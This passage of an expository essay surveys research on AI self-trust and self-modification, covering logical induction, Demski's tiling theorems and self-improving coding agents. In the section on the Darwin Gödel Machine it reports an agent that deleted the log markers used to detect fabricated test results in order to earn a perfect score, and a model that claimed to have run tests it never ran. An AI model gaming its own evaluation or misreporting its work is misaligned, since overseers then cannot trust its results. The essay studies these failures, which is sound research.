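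The springs are useful because they can represent indirect evidence. Suppose Lucy, the AI in Kosoy's example, proves that a sentence s has a probability of at least 0.9. This evidence pulls q up towards 0.9 but has no effect above that, so if Lucy knows nothing else about s, its probability is somewhere between 0.9 and 1. Kosoy accepts such an interval as the answer. Lucy might instead prove only that the statement "s has a probability of at least 0.9" has a probability of at least 0.9. This is weaker evidence for s. Kosoy gives direct proofs a strength of 1 and multiplies by the probability at each level, so this argument has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

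Lucy can therefore learn something from the fact that a proof exists without having □P → P or a special rule for agents.

One reader objected that strong evidence that there is strong evidence for something need not be strong evidence for the thing itself. This is true of evidence in general. Being a penguin is excellent evidence of being a bird, and being a bird is good evidence of being able to fly, but penguins can't fly. Kosoy answered that the strengths multiply, so indirect evidence counts for less. But in this system, the strength of an argument matters only when there is evidence on the other side. Without any, a very weak argument for s moves its probability as far as a strong one would. A chain of 100 levels at 0.995 each would have a strength of only 0.61, yet with no evidence against s, the probability of s would still be 0.995 or more.

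Another reader suspected that Löb's theorem would cause trouble if the system ever proved that a sentence had a probability of exactly 1. Multiplying by 1 removes the discount, so the proof would count exactly as much as a direct proof of the same length. Kosoy replied that the usual notion of consistency doesn't apply to a system designed to work with inconsistent axioms. This doesn't show that the resulting probabilities would be any good. The same reader would have preferred to decide first which properties the probabilities should have, then look for a system that has them. Kosoy thought that the system gave probability 1 to provable sentences of a consistent theory and 0 to refutable ones, but hadn't yet checked how it handled a basic rule for adding probabilities.

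A program can approximate Kosoy's probabilities by ignoring arguments above a certain length, though the time it needs grows exponentially with that length.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Researchers at MIRI started from two properties they wanted a program to have. It should recognize logical relationships between sentences before it can prove either one, for example that two incompatible claims can't both have a probability of 90 per cent. It should also use statistics where it has no better method, and so give "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the researchers could achieve each property separately but found it difficult to combine them.

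Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, achieves both. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 70 cents. The market has three parts:

- **Theorems.** A slow prover publishes a growing list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
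- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price for each sentence.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. It may take longer each day, but only in proportion to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the market if it can gain without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

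They proved that a program can do this. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which their combined strategy can't make a significant profit. This could also lead to paradox, because the traders react to the prices and some sentences are about the prices. No price would be right for "This sentence costs less than 50 cents" if a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 and sell whenever it was 50 or more. So traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, and a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist for all sentences together.

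The prices become coherent only in the limit, not on any particular day, so the argument that coherent probabilities are uncomputable doesn't rule out the program.

### Trusting the axioms

Suppose a program quickly writes out one sentence a day, each a theorem with a very long proof. A logical inductor learns to give each new sentence a probability close to 1 on the day it appears, perhaps centuries before the slow prover reaches it. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying the sentences at low prices and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

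The AI needed something close to this when another machine displayed a lemma without its proof. If every sentence the machine displays is a theorem, and a fast enough program can generate those sentences, a logical inductor will come to believe them from the machine's track record alone.

The same result gives a logical inductor confidence in its own axioms. For each n, take the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 10ⁿ characters." If PA is consistent, PA proves each of these sentences, because each covers only proofs of limited length. A program can write the sentences down easily, so the probability that a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, although checking all the possible proofs would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any computable function in place of 10ⁿ, and also for stronger theories. A logical inductor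 that gets its theorems from PA will learn to trust set theory in the same way, if set theory is consistent. If a program produces a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to recognize them as inconsistent, even when the contradictions are very hard to find.

None of this conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA is consistent, the theorem prevents it from proving that *no* proof of a contradiction exists, and the inductor never becomes certain of that either. Because PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", the sentence's price stays above zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would get an unlimited number of shares for no more than $1, and every one might still pay out because PA never refutes the sentence.

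The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "PA is consistent" therefore settles below 1. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty in a general statement as it sees more instances confirmed. A logical inductor can't do this for the consistency of PA. It expects every particular search for a contradiction to fail but remains unsure about the general claim.

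### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. It learns to estimate its current probabilities almost exactly, and it handles paradoxical sentences in the same way as Christiano's reasoner. For example, if the sentence for each day n is "The inductor's probability for this sentence on day n is below 30 per cent", its probabilities for these sentences approach 30 per cent as n grows. Unlike those of Christiano's reasoner, these probabilities can be computed by a program.

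Its beliefs about its *later* probabilities matter more for self-trust. The probability it gives a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence on some later day. If it expected the price to rise, traders would buy now and sell later.

That isn't yet trust. Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 0.5 and expects to work out the answer tomorrow but to react insanely, becoming certain of A if A is false and certain of not-A if A is true. The average of its expected probabilities is still 0.5. To exclude this, Garrabrant and colleagues start from the following condition:

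Pr_now(A, given that Pr_later(A) > p) ≥ p

If the reasoner learned that it would later give A more than 95 per cent, it would give A at least 95 per cent now, even if A had seemed unlikely before. This is probabilistic self-trust, a natural replacement for □A → A.

The condition is too strong as stated. Let A be the sentence "I will later give A a probability below 95 per cent." Given that the reasoner will later give A more than 95 per cent, A is certainly false, so the reasoner should give A probability 0. The reasoner is right not to defer to its later self here, because it has exact information about that self's probabilities that the later self lacks.

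Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem avoids this by blurring the information. The condition "more than 95 per cent" takes effect gradually over a small range, which can shrink over time, rather than switching on at an exact point. A logical inductor then satisfies the inequality up to an error that approaches zero. It generally trusts its later beliefs but can still disagree with them about a paradox when it knows exactly what they are.

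Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust, because it is about what a system proves, and a high price isn't a proof. The prover that supplies the theorems still uses PA with no new axioms. A probabilistic version of Löb's argument doesn't work in the market either. If PA refutes "Santa Claus exists", the sentence "If I give this sentence at least 90 per cent, Santa Claus exists" is again a paradoxical sentence about its own price. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 90 cents, while the price of "Santa Claus exists" stays at zero.

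The theorem also applies directly to distant days, so the reasoner can trust the beliefs it will have on day 10ⁿ without working through the days in between or multiplying by another 0.995 at each step. A later probability is the output of a program, which gives the same result whichever machine runs it. A logical inductor can trust a faster copy of itself at another station for the same reason it trusts its own future beliefs, as long as the copy receives the same theorems.

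### What the guarantee is worth on a given day

All these results concern what happens eventually. If we set all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices. The AI at the pumping station has to decide about its controller today. The theorems show that its trust in its later beliefs will become reasonable, but not that it already is, and Garrabrant and colleagues say the known bounds on how quickly this happens are poor.

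The figure of 0.995 at the start of this section, by contrast, was definite and available at once, but it depended on a prior and two error rates that probability theory could not justify. A logical inductor could learn such rates from the prover's record, but very inefficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and defend it as a standard for assessing practical methods, which would have to rely on approximations.

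A logical inductor also can't choose which sentences to work on. It spreads its effort over all of them, but an AI that must decide by noon whether to install the controller needs a good probability for one in particular. It's unclear, too, whether a logical inductor has sensible beliefs about what would happen if it did something it can prove it won't do. A belief of this kind led Christiano's reasoner to take 5 when it could have had 9.

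## An expected-utility agent deciding whether to rewrite itself

A logical inductor can come to trust its later beliefs, but it still needs a way to decide whether to rewrite itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study agents that decide by comparing expected utilities. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other. The two agents can be the same program at different times, and trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

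This definition requires much less than the 2013 model, in which an agent had to prove that its successor's actions would meet the goal. The AI at the pumping station can trust its later self even if that self will sometimes make mistakes with the valve, as long as no change the AI could make now looks better. Demski and colleagues also want to apply the definition to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to AIs that should let people modify them.

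### Rewriting oneself and faking it

Suppose the pumping station's AI makes two decisions a day. In the morning it has access to a terminal from which it can edit its own program. In the evening the pressure rises, and it either opens a valve or keeps it shut. The model uses the following terms:

- An *observation* is everything the AI has to go on when it decides, including its memory. Here there are two observations, one in the morning and one in the evening.
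- A *policy* lists one action for each observation, such as "wait in the morning, open the valve in the evening".
- A *self-modifying action* changes the policy. If the AI patches its program in the morning, it will open the valve in the evening, whatever it would otherwise have done.
- Every self-modifying action has an *outwardly identical counterpart* that leaves the policy alone. The AI can fake the patch by typing the same commands without saving the result.

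Under the policy "patch in the morning, keep the valve shut in the evening", the patch overrides the second half, so an onlooker would see the AI type at the terminal and later open the valve. The onlooker would see the same thing under the policy "fake the patch in the morning, open the valve in the evening", which contains no self-modification. Demski and colleagues call this second policy the *effective policy* of the first.

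### Why ordinary expected utility isn't enough

An agent that maximizes expected utility can have reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem to distrust its later self. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that updates its probabilities will refuse. Such an agent would therefore prefer to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay on heads.

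Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. A UDT agent evaluates its options with the probabilities it started with, even after seeing the coin, so it pays without having to bind itself in advance. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and adopts the best. UDT 1.0 considers each observation separately and picks the action with the highest expected utility, while uncertain about how it responds to other observations.

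An agent that chooses one action at a time can earn less than one that chooses a whole policy. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it presses red on the other occasion with probability q, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) for green. Red looks better whenever q is above two thirds, so the agent can end up with $5. Wei Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 to deal with problems like this. An agent using it compares the policies directly and chooses green both times.

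### Two theorems about self-trust

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, *policy fairness*: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It follows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. Any such policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification and is worth exactly as much, so the agent has nothing to gain from the modification. (It may still be indifferent between the two.)

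Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves. But policy fairness excludes one of the main reasons a seed AI would have for rewriting itself. A patch that replaces an hour of calculation with a fixed answer saves electricity, but faking the patch does not. The two policies look the same from outside but aren't equally good. So the theorem does not apply to an AI that rewrites itself to think faster, like the Gödel machine with its faster checker.

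Demski and colleagues were also dissatisfied with this theorem because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on a later one. A powerful agent can't work like that, and under the Vingean principle it should be able to trust its later self without knowing what that self will do.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it leaves the other decisions open. But in the button game it would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so its theorem needs a second assumption, *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's actions, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. The button game violates this when q is high, because pressing green both times is the better policy but green looks worse at each press.

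If policy fairness and policy coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, it might patch itself in the morning. The effective policy would be just as good as the actual one, by policy fairness. Policy coordination then implies that the effective policy's morning action, faking the patch, must look at least as good as patching, which contradicts the strict preference for patching.

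The proof is valid but explains very little. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They wanted a theorem in which the agent trusts itself because it has reasoned about how it makes decisions.

### Faith in joint argmax

Suppose the AI at the pumping station expects these utilities from its ordinary actions:

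| | Valve open in the evening | Valve shut in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the morning | 9 | 4 |
| Fake the patch in the morning | 8 | 3 |

Faking the patch reduces utility by 1 because it wastes the morning. Patching is worth 8, the same as faking the patch and then opening the valve.

The best plan is to wait and then open the valve, but in the morning the AI can only do the first half. Suppose it knows that it will follow a calculation it won't carry out until the evening. (With four numbers the answer is obvious, but a real AI would face far too many possibilities to work through in advance.) If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will decide to open the valve, waiting is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, so it will patch itself and get 8. To leave its program alone, it needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that it will open the valve.

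The main assumption of the third theorem rules out this kind of doubt. The *argmax* of a calculation is the option that comes out best, as opposed to how good that option is. Here the best pair of actions is "wait, open", so its evening half is "open". Write b* for the description "whichever evening action belongs to the best pair". *Faith in joint argmax* is the assumption that

max over a of E(u | a and b*) ≥ max over a and b of E(u | a and b)

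where a is an ordinary morning action, b is a named evening action, and E(u | …) is the utility the AI expects under that condition. The right-hand side is 9. So the AI must expect at least 9 from its best morning action when it knows only that it will do its part of the best plan in the evening, even if it doesn't know what that part is.

The theorem has four other assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't set off another rewrite.
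- *Fine-grained fairness.* Patching is worth as much as faking the patch, given that the AI opens the valve in the evening anyway.
- *Action coordination.* The AI is certain that the evening half of the best pair is also the action that comes out best when it considers the evening alone. This holds in the table, because opening the valve is better whether the AI waited or faked the patch. It can fail in the button game.
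- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The AI is certain that in the evening it will take the action with the highest expected utility. It doesn't have to know which action that is.

The proof compares patching with the best ordinary morning action:

1. By fine-grained fairness, patching is worth the same as "fake the patch, open the valve", which is 8.
2. That is one of the pairs in the table, so it can't be worth more than the best pair, which is worth 9.
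3. **By faith in joint argmax, the AI expects at least 9 from its best morning action, given that it takes the evening half of the best pair.**
4. By action coordination, the evening half of the best pair is the action that its evening calculation will pick.
5. The AI already knows that it will take the action its calculation picks, so this condition adds nothing and we can drop it.
6. The best ordinary morning action is therefore worth at least 9, and the AI has no reason to patch itself.

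The same steps work for any table that meets the assumptions, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. This time the agent reaches that conclusion by reasoning about its own decision procedure.

### How this differs from □P → P

Step 3 plays the same role as the self-trust implication did when a proof-based AI considered building a new controller. That AI had to reason from "the controller can prove that this action serves the goal" to "this action serves the goal". Here the AI has to reason from "my calculation will pick this action" to "this action is as good as the best one I could name". Both AIs rely on the quality of reasoning that hasn't been done yet.

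Faith in joint argmax is only an inequality between two expected values, and it doesn't let the AI conclude that something is true because the AI believes it. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 10 if Santa Claus exists and 0 if he doesn't, whatever it does. If it gives Santa Claus a probability of 0.001, both sides of the inequality are 0.01. The inequality holds, and the AI has no reason to change the probability. Löb's proof needs a step from "P has a proof" to P, and faith in joint argmax doesn't provide one.

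An ideal agent can also satisfy the inequality easily. If it has already worked out that its calculation will pick "open", then "whichever action my calculation picks" is the same as "open", and the two sides are equal. Faith in joint argmax is demanding because a real agent can't do all its calculations in advance, whereas □P → P is unsafe however much computing power the agent has.

This doesn't quite prove that the theorem's assumptions are consistent. They contain expected values inside other expected values, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's reasoner has those, but it can't always be certain which of two probabilities it assigns is higher, and an argmax can depend on that. Demski and colleagues say working within Christiano's framework would improve their theorem, though the result would still be unrealistic because no program can compute the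 framework's probabilities.

They also consider faith in joint argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent has to value its later actions as accurately as if it could predict them, even though it doesn't have to predict them. It may also overestimate them, so the theorem covers an AI that is wrongly confident in its later decisions.

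The limits on self-modification are severe as well. Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can relax them, but not completely. If a rewrite changes an agent's behaviour forever, the agent never sees all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience how good such rewrites are.

A patch in this model must also specify the action it forces. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier attempt at such a theorem, shows why. Suppose a fair environment rewards you for doing the hamster dance, and you are fairly sure, but not certain, of the steps. You would do better to hand control of your body to a program that knows the dance. If you could work out the program's next move, you could copy it and remain in charge. Because you can't, you have a reason to modify yourself even though the environment is fair. A seed AI choosing between itself and a better reasoner is in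 much the same position.

Demski has since relaxed another restriction. In *Understanding Trust*, self-modifying actions form a separate class and always succeed. In his second paper, *Communication & Trust*, every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, according to his *understanding trust project update* (2026). He considers this an incremental improvement.

### When the agent's faith is slightly wrong

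A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the left-hand side of the inequality to fall short by an error ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modifying action, but by no more than ε. The error doesn't grow because the original proof uses faith in joint argmax only once and none of the other steps can increase it.

In the example, the AI that was 70 per cent sure of its evening decision valued waiting at 7.5 instead of 9, an error of 1.5. It preferred patching by 0.5, which is within the limit. If it had been 90 per cent sure, it would have valued waiting at 8.5, an error of 0.5, and left its program alone.

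The other two assumptions about the agent's decisions can also be slightly wrong. If the AI is only nearly certain that it will follow its calculation, or that in the evening it would choose the evening half of the best plan, each doubt adds an error, and the total is the sum of all three errors.

This is a big advantage over the proof-based model, where one false instance of □P → P is enough to make the system prove something false. But a small error can still lead the AI to rewrite itself, because an agent that maximizes expected utility will act on a preference of 0.01 if nothing else is better. If the patch also removes a safeguard that the utility function doesn't value, the designers may lose a great deal even though the agent expects to gain only 0.01.

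The follow-up also shows that, under certain conditions, the average error approaches zero as an agent repeats the same decisions and learns from the rewards. The average can approach zero even if the errors never stop. An AI that made an error of 1 only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would meet this standard, and a single irreversible rewrite on one of those days could do lasting harm.

One set of conditions requires, among other things, that the AI learn nothing about its evening action from its morning action. Another set doesn't require this if the AI commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though on a shrinking share of days. The AI never has to patch itself to find out what a patch is worth, because faking the patch and opening the valve gives the same result as a real patch. But it would have to keep the valve shut on some evenings while the pressure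 rises, which the people running a pumping station might not allow. An agent that faces a decision only once can't learn this way.

### Starting probabilities for an agent that is still thinking

Demski and colleagues expect a more realistic theorem to build on logical induction, but logical induction is hard to combine with UDT. A UDT agent acts on the probabilities it started with, and a logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to compute. In his essay *coherent care* (2026), written while he was preparing his next theorem, Demski counts the need for a starting set of probabilities as a real drawback of UDT. It remains unclear which mathematical truths those probabilities should already take into account.

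A sensible agent would use what it had worked out since then whenever this was to its advantage. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on the coin problem. The coin is now biased, every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. What it should do depends on how the predictor decides about the $100:

- If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses, UDT 1.1 estimates the bias from them. It pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11, since the possible $100 then outweighs the possible loss of $10.
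- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays, as it would with a fair coin.

UDT therefore already behaves like an agent that updates, except when it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what the agent learns by thinking, but it isn't obvious what should count as an observation in that case. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited result about self-trust for logical inductors. In his current research, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski sets UDT aside and considers two logical inductors that do update. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, the other represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other.

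### Whether self-modification can wait

When Demski invited people to join this research in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. He thought significantly better theorems were achievable, but that they were a long way from yielding any non-obvious advice for designers.

A commenter thought the Löbian obstacle was important for an AI that would improve itself all the way to superintelligence, but that it made the research much harder. The commenter suggested that it might be better to begin with systems that have a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm stays the same while what it produces becomes very powerful. The commenter thought current deep learning was such a system, and expected it to be easier to argue that systems of this kind end up with desirable properties.

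Demski answered that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. Theorems about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to requiring a proof for every action. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hoped to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's Lemma, a related result whose proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence. Others still pursue the proof-based approach. *Working through a small tiling result* proposes changing what the agent has to prove about its successors.

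The fixed upper level did not convince Demski either. He asked how anyone could be confident that such a system was not improving itself. Without knowing what algorithm a trained system runs, he argued, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thought it was not enough to know what the system would eventually converge to, because any interesting system would take too long to get there. The commenter replied that good guarantees for the whole system would include showing that its parts were too contained to improve themselves, but admitted that aligning those parts was very hard and doubted that people could learn to do it within two decades.

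The two hardly disagree about Löb's theorem, since both would set it aside for now. Demski seems to have the better argument about the fixed upper level. A trained AI that can write and run programs can build a successor without changing the algorithm that trained it. The two-layer design for a Gödel machine had the same weakness. A fixed learning algorithm makes a system easier to study, but whether the AI would keep its safeguards in a successor still depends on how it judges its own reasoning.

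## Present-day systems that use separate proof checkers or tests

AI systems in use today seldom have to state how far they trust their own reasoning, because their developers use something else to check it. A language model can write a mathematical proof, and a separate program can check it. If an agent concludes that a change to its code will help, researchers can run the changed agent on a set of tasks and look at its score. Neither practice requires the system to assert □P → P about its own proofs.

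### Proofs that another program checks

Suppose a language model writes a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The model also writes a proof that the algorithm is fast and always correct, and the proof checker Lean accepts it.

Nobody has to trust the model to believe the theorem. Lean accepts a proof only if a small part of the program, the kernel, can verify every step, and it makes no difference whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. But a reader still has to trust the following:

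- **The kernel.** A bug could let an invalid step through.
- **The axioms.** Lean comes with a few standard ones, but an author can add others, including one that simply asserts the theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so this is easy to check.
- **The translation.** Lean checks a formal statement, and someone has to compare that statement with what it is meant to express. For the 3-SAT algorithm, the formal version has to define running time. If the definition accidentally let an algorithm do unlimited work in a single step, a fast algorithm would be trivial to find, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem.

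Logicians have also tried to verify the kernel, which partly means showing that it follows Lean's rules. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a second checker, written in Lean, that can check Lean's main library of mathematics. It also reports first steps towards a proof that this checker implements the rules correctly. A second checker is useful even without that proof, because a bug that makes one program accept an invalid step does no harm if the other rejects it.

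Showing that the rules themselves never lead to a contradiction is harder. If Lean's rules are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove it. John Harrison faced the same limit with another checker in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). He used HOL Light to prove the consistency of a weaker version of itself that lacks the axiom of infinity. To prove the consistency of the full version, he had to add an axiom that provides larger sets, much as Fallenstein and Kumar later did for HOL4. Verification can remove programming errors from a checker, but its users still have to accept its axioms on other grounds.

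A sound kernel rejects every invalid proof, even if a model submits a million of them, so an unreliable model can still produce reliable theorems. But a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug that no human author would have hit, so a kernel's clean record on human-written proofs is weaker evidence that it can be trusted on proofs from such a search.

Checking proofs this way requires only the weakest form of trust, accepting a proof one has checked. The AI at the pumping station could check the lemma on the display this way only if the other machine also sent the lemma's proof. Such checking also wouldn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because approving a controller that acts on whatever Lean accepts requires believing that everything Lean accepts is true. At present that belief comes from people, who have read the kernel and used it for years and don't need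 Lean to prove them right.

### Agents that rewrite themselves and take a test

Most changes that improve an AI cannot be proved to be improvements. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool for running tests. Though it seems obviously useful to a coding agent, a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They concluded that Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof was impossible to meet in practice, and replaced it with experiments.

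Their system improves a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The model itself stays fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but almost any agent can be chosen.
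2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's test and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each agent was tested on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on 200 in total if it was among the best. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves an editor that could change part of a file, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose between them. One run on SWE-bench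 took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so better agents did not create their own successors, and the best score was 39.0 per cent. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and the best score was 23.0 per cent. The archive matters because the benefit of a change can appear several generations later, and two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

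The agents can't change how the archive works or how the system picks parents, so part of the system stays fixed, as in Yudkowsky's repair for the Gödel machine. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends this design by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that generates their modifications.

A test score is statistical evidence, and picking the best of many agents weakens it. Suppose 40 agents can each solve half of all tasks. On a test of 60 tasks, luck moves a typical score by about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the best of the 40 will probably score about 64 per cent without being any better than the rest. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is too large for luck alone, but the Polyglot results show the effect of choosing a winner on a small test. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the tasks used during the run and 30.7 on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14 on both.

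### An agent that removed the evidence

An agent can get an undeserved score by luck or by making up results. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agents from making up results. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and described the outcome without running anything. To detect this, the scoring program relied on markers that the agent's own code put in its log.

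One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had removed them, so the scoring program could no longer detect invented results. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

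A perfect score is evidence of a solution only if it is more likely with a solution than without one. That was true when the researchers designed the score, but not once the search could find agents that disabled the detector. A Gödel machine with a self-trust axiom would have a similar problem, because it could prove that a rewrite was useful without knowing anything about it. The causes differ, since a designer could have kept this log out of the agent's reach, but Löb's theorem applies however carefully the designer protects the prover.

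### Higher scores and hidden tests

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) compares several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Mendel Gödel Machine has the highest score on a SWE-bench subset, at 78.3 per cent, against 50.0 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at one task before it edited its code. The system that Liu, Liu and colleagues describe in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) can also show it another agent's attempt at the same task, or two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from an accident.

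The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used a newer language model and their first agent already solved 68.3 per cent. The gain of 10 percentage points is six more tasks out of 60. The gain on Polyglot was much larger, from 50.8 to about 93 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also took agents that had improved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Their own agent's score rose from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent. An agent from an earlier method, which had gained 27 points on Polyglot, fell to 13.3 per cent. The fall is small enough to be chance, but the large gain on Polyglot showed no sign of carrying over.

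*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites an agent that does AI research. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task. To make the test harder to game, the system decides whether to keep a rewrite using a second score, on data the agent never sees. In eight days, AIDE² considered 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

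Srikanth and colleagues then measured cheating on a kind of task the system had not used for selection. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips, and the researchers measured how often a speedup on the isolated test failed to carry over to real training runs. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39 per cent. The drop is encouraging, but 32 per cent is still high for a process whose outputs are meant to count as evidence.

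In one of the accepted changes, the agent patched a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the patch repaired the test and did not exploit it. But this agent, like the one that removed the markers, could change how its own work was scored.

They also tested whether a better research agent is better at improving research agents. They put an agent from halfway through the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the agent their engineers had built. After three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and they called the result inconclusive. This comparison comes closest to what a seed AI needs to know before it hands over to a successor, but it was too expensive to settle. A false positive would also be harmful, because a rewrite accepted by luck becomes the starting point for all later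 ones.

None of these systems change the language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a model that edited some of its own. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, then had to submit or withdraw it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on mathematics problems it had never seen. Its developers still want a person to approve every model that an AI makes from itself.

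Self-improvement of this kind is also still limited in scope. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (December 2026), Yi and Gosai tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7 per cent of the gap between the two. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived.

### Whether an AI needs proofs about itself

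These systems make progress without proving anything about themselves, which seems to support Jacob Steinhardt's 2013 objection that Löb's theorem was unlikely to matter in practice. Steinhardt was then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification.

His main example was program analysis. An analyser takes a program and a specification, such as "never reads memory before allocating it", and reports that the program meets the specification, that it doesn't, or that the analysis reached no verdict. No analyser can settle every case, but one that can leave some cases undecided can be useful and never wrong. An analyser can even examine its own code. If an AI proposes a change to itself and the analyser reaches no verdict, the AI can propose a different change that is easier to analyse.

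One reply was that analysers succeed because a programmer has already worked out the form of the proof, and the program only fills in the details. A general AI would have to devise the proofs itself. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2013, because language models can write long proofs that Lean accepts.

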